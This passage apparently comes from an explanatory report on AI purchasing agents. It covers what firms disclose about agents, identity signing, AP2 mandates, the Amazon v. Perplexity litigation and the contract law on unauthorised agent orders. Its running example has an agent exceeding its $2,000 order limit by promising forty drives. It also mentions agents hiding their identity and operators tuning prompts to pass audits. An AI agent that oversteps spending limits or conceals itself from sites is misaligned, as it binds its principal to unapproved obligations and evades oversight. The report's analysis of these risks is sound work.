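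The best reply to the objection is that software can read the declarations. The supplier's order system could check fifty files every night and ask for a deposit from any customer whose agent can cancel after packing. Software can also assume the worst when information is missing, as Grossman expected rational buyers to do. The Model Context Protocol's cautious defaults for missing annotations already work this way.

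This works only if the declarations use the same fields with the same meanings. A language model would have to interpret a paragraph of prose, and it might make mistakes. Even a model that reads the information correctly can make bad decisions, as the auction results show. But extra information sometimes prevented simple errors. In 90 bargaining sessions at each level of information, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a loss-making offer eight times with the least information, five times with coarse information and never with full information.

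People would still need to read a few things themselves. For example, a sales clerk about to pack forty drives needs to see "An email from our agent is not an order" in the email, because the clerk may never open the order system.

### What a declaration gives an attacker

A detailed declaration also helps anyone who wants to misuse the agent. If the firm announces that nobody reviews payments below $500, a fraudster can send invoices for $490. If it announces that its mail filter looks for digits, a dishonest supplier can try to get the agent to write "forty" instead of "40". An exact list of tools and versions might reveal that one has a known security flaw.

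As with order limits, secrecy is only weak protection, because someone can find the threshold by trial and error. But each test invoice takes time and may leave a log entry that somebody notices, so publishing the threshold makes the fraud easier.

A principle of cryptography, set out by Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883, is that a system should stay secure even if an enemy knows everything about it except the key. A firm can safely publish protections that meet this standard. For example, software that rejects every order above $2,000 still protects the firm after a thief learns the limit, although the firm may have commercial reasons to keep the figure private. A filter that looks for digits no longer protects the firm once a thief knows how it works, so the firm should fix it and, in the meantime, describe it only to people who have to manage or audit it.

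How much a firm can disclose also depends on who receives the declaration. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) sorts deployments into three tiers: one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations deploy agents under shared rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. With each tier, the deploying organisation has less control over what can go wrong. The firm can therefore share more with a supplier who has signed a contract, or with a marketplace that can expel members for misuse, than it puts on a public web page.

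A firm could also use security as an excuse to hide something embarrassing, such as a $2,000 limit that exists only in the prompt. An independent auditor who can see the details makes this harder.

### Who should have each fact

For the parts-buying agent, the allocation might look like this. "Auditor" means an independent reviewer who has agreed to keep the details confidential.

| Fact | Who should have it | Why |
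|---|---|---|
| Who answers for the agent, and how to reach them | Operator and counterparty | The supplier needs somebody to call when an order looks wrong |
| Which messages count as orders | Operator and counterparty | A supplier could otherwise ship forty drives because of an email |
| Whether a person can still refuse a deal, and for how long | Operator and counterparty | The supplier has to decide how long to hold stock at the quoted price |
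| When the agent can cancel, and at what cost | Operator and counterparty | It affects the deposit and reveals little about what the firm would pay |
| The $2,000 cap per order | Operator and auditor | A supplier needs to know only that a particular quote is too high for the agent |
| The most the firm would pay for a particular item | Operator | In the server example, a supplier who knows the $1,000 figure can get $700 or more |
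| The $10,000 monthly cap and how much is left | Operator and auditor | The operator uses it to limit losses, while a supplier could treat it as a sales target |
| The total quantity the firm needs | Operator, and counterparties if several can compete and there is time | Suppliers can prepare stock, but a single supplier could exploit an urgent need |
| The delivery date | Operator and counterparty | The supplier can't plan the shipment without it |
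| The cost of missing the delivery date | Operator | It shows how much extra the firm would pay to avoid a delay |
| The payment size above which a person reviews it | Operator and auditor | A fraudster could keep invoices just below it |
| The full tool list, credentials and mail-filter rules | Operator and auditor | They show what the agent can do and also where to attack it |
| The model, the prompt version and the results of adherence tests | Operator and auditor | The operator needs them to judge soft limits, and a rival agent could exploit a known weakness |
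| The log of actions and approvals | Operator and auditor, with a counterparty seeing entries about its own orders | It can settle a dispute without revealing the firm's other purchases |
| The auditor's unpublished test cases | Auditor only | An operator who knew them could adjust the prompt until the agent passed |

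## What a counterparty can check and rely on

A supplier who reads that the purchasing agent can cancel an order until it ships has only the firm's word for it. Before packing anything, the supplier wants to know whether it is dealing with an AI agent and whose, whether the agent may place this order, and who pays if the agent has exceeded its instructions. Evidence on one of these points often leaves the others open. For example, a supplier can be certain that an email came from the firm's agent without knowing whether the firm will pay for forty drives.

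### Whether it is an agent, and whose

Few developers of well-known agents document how a counterparty could recognise their agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recorded what the developers of 30 prominent agents had made public by 31 December 2025. For 21 of these, it found no documented practice of disclosing by default that an AI is acting. Seven had stable identifiers that a website could check. Six explicitly used browser-like identifiers and home or local internet addresses, so their traffic looked like a person's. Only one, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests.

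For these figures, Staufer and colleagues counted documentation and didn't run experiments on the agents, so some of the 21 may announce themselves anyway. They gave each company four weeks to correct its entry, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. The index covers general-purpose products from large or popular developers, so a small vendor's purchasing agent could be better or worse. Business platforms generally leave disclosure to their customers, so the parts-buying firm may have to write its own notice even if it rents the agent.

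Some identifiers are much easier to fake than others. A user-agent string is a line of text that a browser or other program sends with each web request to identify itself, and any program can send a false one. An internet address is harder to fake, but it identifies an agent only if the agent runs on its developer's servers, because an agent running on its owner's laptop has the owner's address.

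A signed request is even harder to fake. The developer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. Its software signs parts of the request with the private key, and the website checks the signature with the public key. The check fails if someone has altered those parts or signed with a different key. A supplier who receives a signed request from ChatGPT Agent therefore knows which product sent it, but the signature alone doesn't show which customer the agent is working for or what that customer has allowed.

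ChatGPT Agent signs its requests with a method published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Engineers at Cloudflare and Google have proposed a common way for bots to use the method. A bot's operator publishes its keys at a fixed web address, and each signed request points to that address. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, which is not a standard. Anyone can submit one, and it expires after six months unless someone updates it.

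Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design those systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. This duty would cover the purchasing agent's emails to a sales clerk in the EU, but probably not its calls to the supplier's order system, because no person receives them.

Article 13 comes closer to requiring a declaration of the action interface, but it covers only high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Providers must supply instructions that cover the system's capabilities, limitations and human oversight. Under the 2026 amendments, this duty begins on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys. An agent that buys computer parts is unlikely to count as high-risk, and even if it did,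 the instructions would go to its operator. Neither article gives a supplier the right to know what the agent may spend.

### Amazon and Perplexity

An agent that identifies itself is easy to block, which is central to Amazon's dispute with Perplexity. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, accusing it of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a person, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025).

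*Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (Smith, 2026), an opinion of the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court, describes how Perplexity's Comet works on the user's own computer. The assistant takes screenshots of the browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for navigating the site. Those servers never contact Amazon's directly, so Amazon sees requests from a customer's computer and can't easily tell the assistant from the customer. A user-agent string naming the assistant would have let Amazon identify and block it, but Perplexity decided not to send one.

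A district court granted Amazon an injunction against Perplexity in March 2026, and the Ninth Circuit threw it out in August. The federal anti-hacking law applies to whoever "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation. Judge Smith concluded that on these facts the user accesses Amazon's computers, using Perplexity's assistant as a tool. He also warned that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. The opinion is explicitly narrow. It doesn't decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what the assistant does, and it leaves Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service.

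Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, as Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reported. The court left it in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Amazon then turned to contract law. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, which also accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The evening before, Amazon had started blocking Muse, Meta's new personal agent. Users saw a notice that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use". Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta had said at launch that Muse can't see people's passwords or payment methods.

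In Amazon's case against Perplexity, the judge indicated at a hearing on 20 November that a claim about tinkering by Perplexity's employees might be viable (Eslinger (2026), in *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). On 1 December, the judge dismissed part of the amended suit but let the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger (2026), in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). Those claims could still fail, so it remains unclear whether a shop can force an agent to identify itself.

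Amazon has commercial as well as security reasons to want identification. It is discussing a deal with Meta to let Muse into its store, and the talks depend on search results and advertising, according to AdExchanger's *Amazon Muses On A New Agentic Shopping Policy; Google Offers Some Transparency*, which cites Fortune. Personalised ads don't influence an agent the way they influence a person.

An operator has little reason to identify its agent if doing so only gets the agent blocked. Chan and colleagues suggest encouraging identification by giving agents a separate channel with looser request limits. For example, a parts supplier could let identified agents check prices every minute and everyone else every ten minutes. The parts-buying firm should read its suppliers' terms before it deploys an agent, because using an agent that a supplier has prohibited could breach its contract.

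### Linking an agent to a firm and to claims about it

The supplier still needs to connect the agent to somebody who can pay. Chan and colleagues use the term identity binding for verifying a legal identity and then linking it to an agent or its actions. A website where the firm has a verified account already does much of this, but two agents that meet by email have no comparable system. A trusted intermediary could hold the firm's identity and reveal it only in a dispute, much as internet providers can identify a customer in a criminal investigation.

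The link must be to a particular instance of the agent, which is the model together with one user's tools, memory and history. One firm using a model might check every order while another using the same model checks none, so a supplier can learn very little about either firm from the model's name.

Certification adds claims about the instance, which the firm, the developer or an auditor could make, such as which tools it can use, how much autonomy it has, or how it handles confidential information. If an auditor has tried to push a $2,600 order through the firm's purchasing software and failed, its certificate is better evidence of the $2,000 limit than the firm's announcement. But somebody has to revoke the certificate if the firm raises the limit or gives the agent a browser. The supplier also has to check that the certificate belongs to the agent it is dealing with, because a fraudster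 could present a copy.

Some claims may be impossible to certify. Chan and colleagues doubt that anyone can usefully bound the chance that an agent will ever break a safety constraint. An auditor can be much more confident in certifying that software blocks large orders than in certifying that the agent will never promise too much in an email.

The certifier may also be unreliable. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, later TrustARC, which certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them at all. An earlier study they cite found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one. This could happen with agents too, since the firms with the least control over their agents might be the most eager to buy a certificate. So far there is little independent testing to certify. Staufer and colleagues found documented third-party testing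 for only 3 of the 30 agents in their index.

An agent ID uniquely identifies an instance of an agent, and can also carry the instance's certificates and its link to a legal identity. It could connect a delivery sub-agent to the purchasing agent that created it, or show that the same agent had made unauthorised promises to three suppliers. An ordinary access token can't do this because it works with only one service. But an attacker could steal an ID, or use it to find and target a particular firm's agent. IDs are also useful only if counterparties recognise them. Until that is common, a supplier that receives an unexpected order for forty drives can phone the firm on a number it has found independently, as it would with any new buyer.

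### How a signed mandate works

A supplier that knows whose agent it is dealing with still needs to know whether the agent may place this order. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in 2025, uses digitally signed records, called mandates, to show what somebody has authorised. A checkout mandate covers the purchase and a payment mandate covers the payment. Either kind can be open, setting constraints on a future purchase, or closed, authorising a specific one.

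| | Open | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout mandate | Six drives, at most $145 each, by Friday | Six drives of a named model at $140 each, delivered on Thursday |
| Payment mandate | At most $870 from the firm's card | $840 from the firm's card to this supplier |

In the protocol's "human present" mode, the user sees the final checkout and directly approves both it and the payment. In the "human not present" mode, the user approves only the constraints. The purchase of six drives might then go as follows, with the details of the supplier's signature taken from *ap2 mandates*, part of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for transactions between shopping agents and merchants.

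1. The owner approves the constraints, which become the open mandates.
2. The agent requests a checkout from the supplier. The supplier's system returns the model, quantity, price and delivery date, and signs them.
3. The agent puts the supplier's full signed checkout into a closed checkout mandate and signs the whole thing.
4. The agent also prepares a closed payment mandate for $840.
5. The supplier checks the signature on the checkout mandate and confirms that the terms inside are the ones it signed.
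6. The supplier's payment processor accepts or rejects the payment mandate. A signed receipt then goes to the agent and to the credential provider, which manages the firm's payment details.

The agent signs both the terms and the supplier's signature on them. If the supplier later charges $155 a drive, the firm can produce a record of the $140 price with the supplier's signature. If the firm claims it ordered only four drives, the supplier can produce the agent's signature on an order for six. UCP therefore describes the checkout mandate as protecting the business and the payment mandate as protecting the funds.

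The check would fail if the two systems wrote the same terms slightly differently, for example with the price before the quantity. UCP therefore requires both sides to put the data into one standard form first.

A supplier can also announce in advance that it accepts mandates. Under UCP, a business lists its support in a file at a standard address on its website, and the feature applies only if the agent's platform supports it too. A supplier could also publish the evidence it requires for each kind of action. It might require no evidence before quoting a price, a verified business account before reserving stock, and a closed mandate before shipping.

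The AP2 protocol is still changing. According to FARIGATE, which makes software that checks AP2 mandates, the mandates in version 0.2 differ from the "intent, cart and payment" mandates described in press coverage of the first version. FARIGATE also reports that AP2 is now part of the work of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for authentication standards.

### What the signature proves

A valid signature on a closed mandate is good evidence that whoever controls the key signed these exact terms and that nobody has changed them since, but it doesn't prove that the owner read them. AP2's documentation describes a closed mandate as capturing the user's or the agent's authorisation, and the supplier receives one whichever AP2 mode the firm uses. A supplier who needs to know whether a person approved the final order should therefore ask.

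The agent can also sign for the wrong thing. If the owner wanted drives for a file server and the agent chose a model that doesn't fit, the mandate is still valid as long as the drives meet the typed constraints. An instruction like "don't overpay" can't constrain anything until somebody turns it into a figure such as $145. A thief with the firm's key could also produce a valid signature.

An open mandate can also reveal the firm's $145 ceiling to the supplier. The mandates use a format that lets the sender withhold individual fields, so the operator should check which fields of the open mandate a supplier can read.

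Finally, a mandate covers only the purchase it describes, and the agent's email about forty drives has no mandate attached. A supplier that never ships without a mandate doesn't need to work out what the email meant. The protocol doesn't protect a supplier that ships on the basis of an email alone.

### Actual and apparent authority

When a human employee promises too much, agency law helps determine whether the employer must honour the promise. Actual authority covers what the employee reasonably believes the employer wants, based on what the employer has communicated. Apparent authority covers what an outsider reasonably believes the employee may do, based on the employer's own words or conduct. An employee can't create apparent authority just by claiming to have it.

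Suppose the same rules apply to the purchasing agent. It had no actual authority to buy forty drives for $5,600, because the firm had limited it to $2,000 an order. But it may have had apparent authority. The firm gave it an email address on the firm's domain, let it negotiate prices, and perhaps paid for earlier purchases it arranged by email. A supplier could reasonably conclude from this that the agent is authorized to buy drives. That conclusion would be less reasonable if every earlier purchase had come with a purchase order number and this one didn't.

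These rules apply to software only by analogy. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of its user, not as a legal agent. Smith likewise called Perplexity's assistant a tool, though only for the purposes of the anti-hacking law. On this view, the email is the firm's own, and a court would ask whether a reasonable supplier would have read it as an acceptance.

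Both approaches depend on what the supplier could reasonably believe, but treating the agent as a tool is probably worse for the firm. An employer can argue that its employee had no authority, whereas a firm whose tool sent the wrong message has to argue that it made a mistake. Courts are usually reluctant to release a party from its own mistake unless the other side knew or should have known about it.

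### Statutes and model rules on automated contracts

In the United States, the firm can't escape the contract merely because nobody read the email before it went out. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), which every state except New York has adopted, software can form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed what it did. The official comments state that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. They also leave courts to adapt the law if software one day acts autonomously instead of just automatically.

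The act's special rule for mistakes protects people who deal with software. If the supplier's clerk types 40 instead of 4 into an automated ordering system that offers no chance to correct the entry, the clerk can cancel under certain conditions. The firm has no equivalent right when its own agent makes the same mistake, and has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. It binds nobody until a legislature enacts it. Under the model law, the parties can agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they don't, the actions are attributed to the person who uses the system to carry them out. The firm and its regular suppliers could therefore agree in writing that only numbered purchase orders count as the firm's actions.

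Under the model law, a supplier also can't rely on an automated action if the firm couldn't reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the firm didn't expect it. Careful testing could make this protection harder for a firm to use. If its tests showed unauthorised promises in 1% of negotiations, it would struggle to argue that the next one was unexpected. But a firm that let an untested agent negotiate could hardly claim to be surprised either, so this would be a poor reason to avoid testing.

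The European Law Institute, an independent body that proposes legal reforms, has published model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts. They too treat the assistant's actions as those of the consumer who uses it. The rules are not law and don't cover a firm's purchases, but they suggest that European and American lawyers agree on this starting point.

### Whether a published limit protects the principal

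*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) suggests that publishing an agent's limits may not be enough for a firm to avoid all this. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him that he could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it also linked to a page on the same site that said the airline didn't give these reductions after travel.

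Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have read the correct page and that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected both arguments. It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and that Moffatt had no reason to know that one part was more accurate than another. It ordered Air Canada to pay him C$812.02, including interest and fees.

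The decision doesn't bind other courts. It also concerned a consumer who relied on false information, and a tribunal might expect a business to check more carefully before shipping $5,600 of goods. Still, publishing the correct rule one click away from the wrong answer didn't protect the airline.

How much a limit protects the purchasing firm probably depends on what the supplier knew.

| The supplier | For example | Likely result |
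|---|---|---|
| Knew of the limit | It signed an agreement that only numbered purchase orders are binding | The firm doesn't owe for the forty drives |
| Could have known | The limit is on a page of the firm's website that the supplier never visited | Uncertain |
| Could not have known | The $2,000 cap is only in the firm's purchasing software | The limit doesn't help the firm against this supplier |

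Even a supplier who knew of the limit may have a case if the firm didn't follow its own rule. If the firm paid for three emailed orders in the spring, the supplier could reasonably think that a fourth was fine. A false declaration can also make an unauthorised order more convincing. Suppose the firm has announced that its software blocks orders above $2,000, but the limit is only in the agent's prompt. If a typed order for $2,600 arrives, the supplier may well assume that a person approved it, because according to the firm, the agent couldn't have sent it alone.

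When a supplier could have known about a limit, much depends on where the firm put the notice. A supplier has little reason to search a customer's website before answering an email, but would find it much harder to ignore a sentence in the email itself or a declaration that its order system had downloaded the night before. The size of the order matters too. If a firm that usually buys six drives seems to want forty cartons for $106,400, a careful supplier would ask before shipping, even if nobody had published a limit.

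A secret limit can stop an order from going out, but it doesn't change what an outsider can reasonably believe about an email that did go out. The firm can still follow the advice to keep spending caps from suppliers, because it can tell them which messages are binding without disclosing any amounts. Telling suppliers that "an email from our agent is not an order" protects the firm against a promise of any size and doesn't help a supplier set its price.

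The amount at stake may be less than the order's price. If the firm takes six of the 40 drives and the supplier sells the other 34 elsewhere for $130 each, the supplier has lost $340 plus the cost of finding another buyer. It has lost more if it turned away a customer or ordered the drives specially. If the firm has to cover that loss, it may try to recover the money from the vendor that rented it the agent. Its chances will depend largely on their contract, which the supplier has probably never seen.
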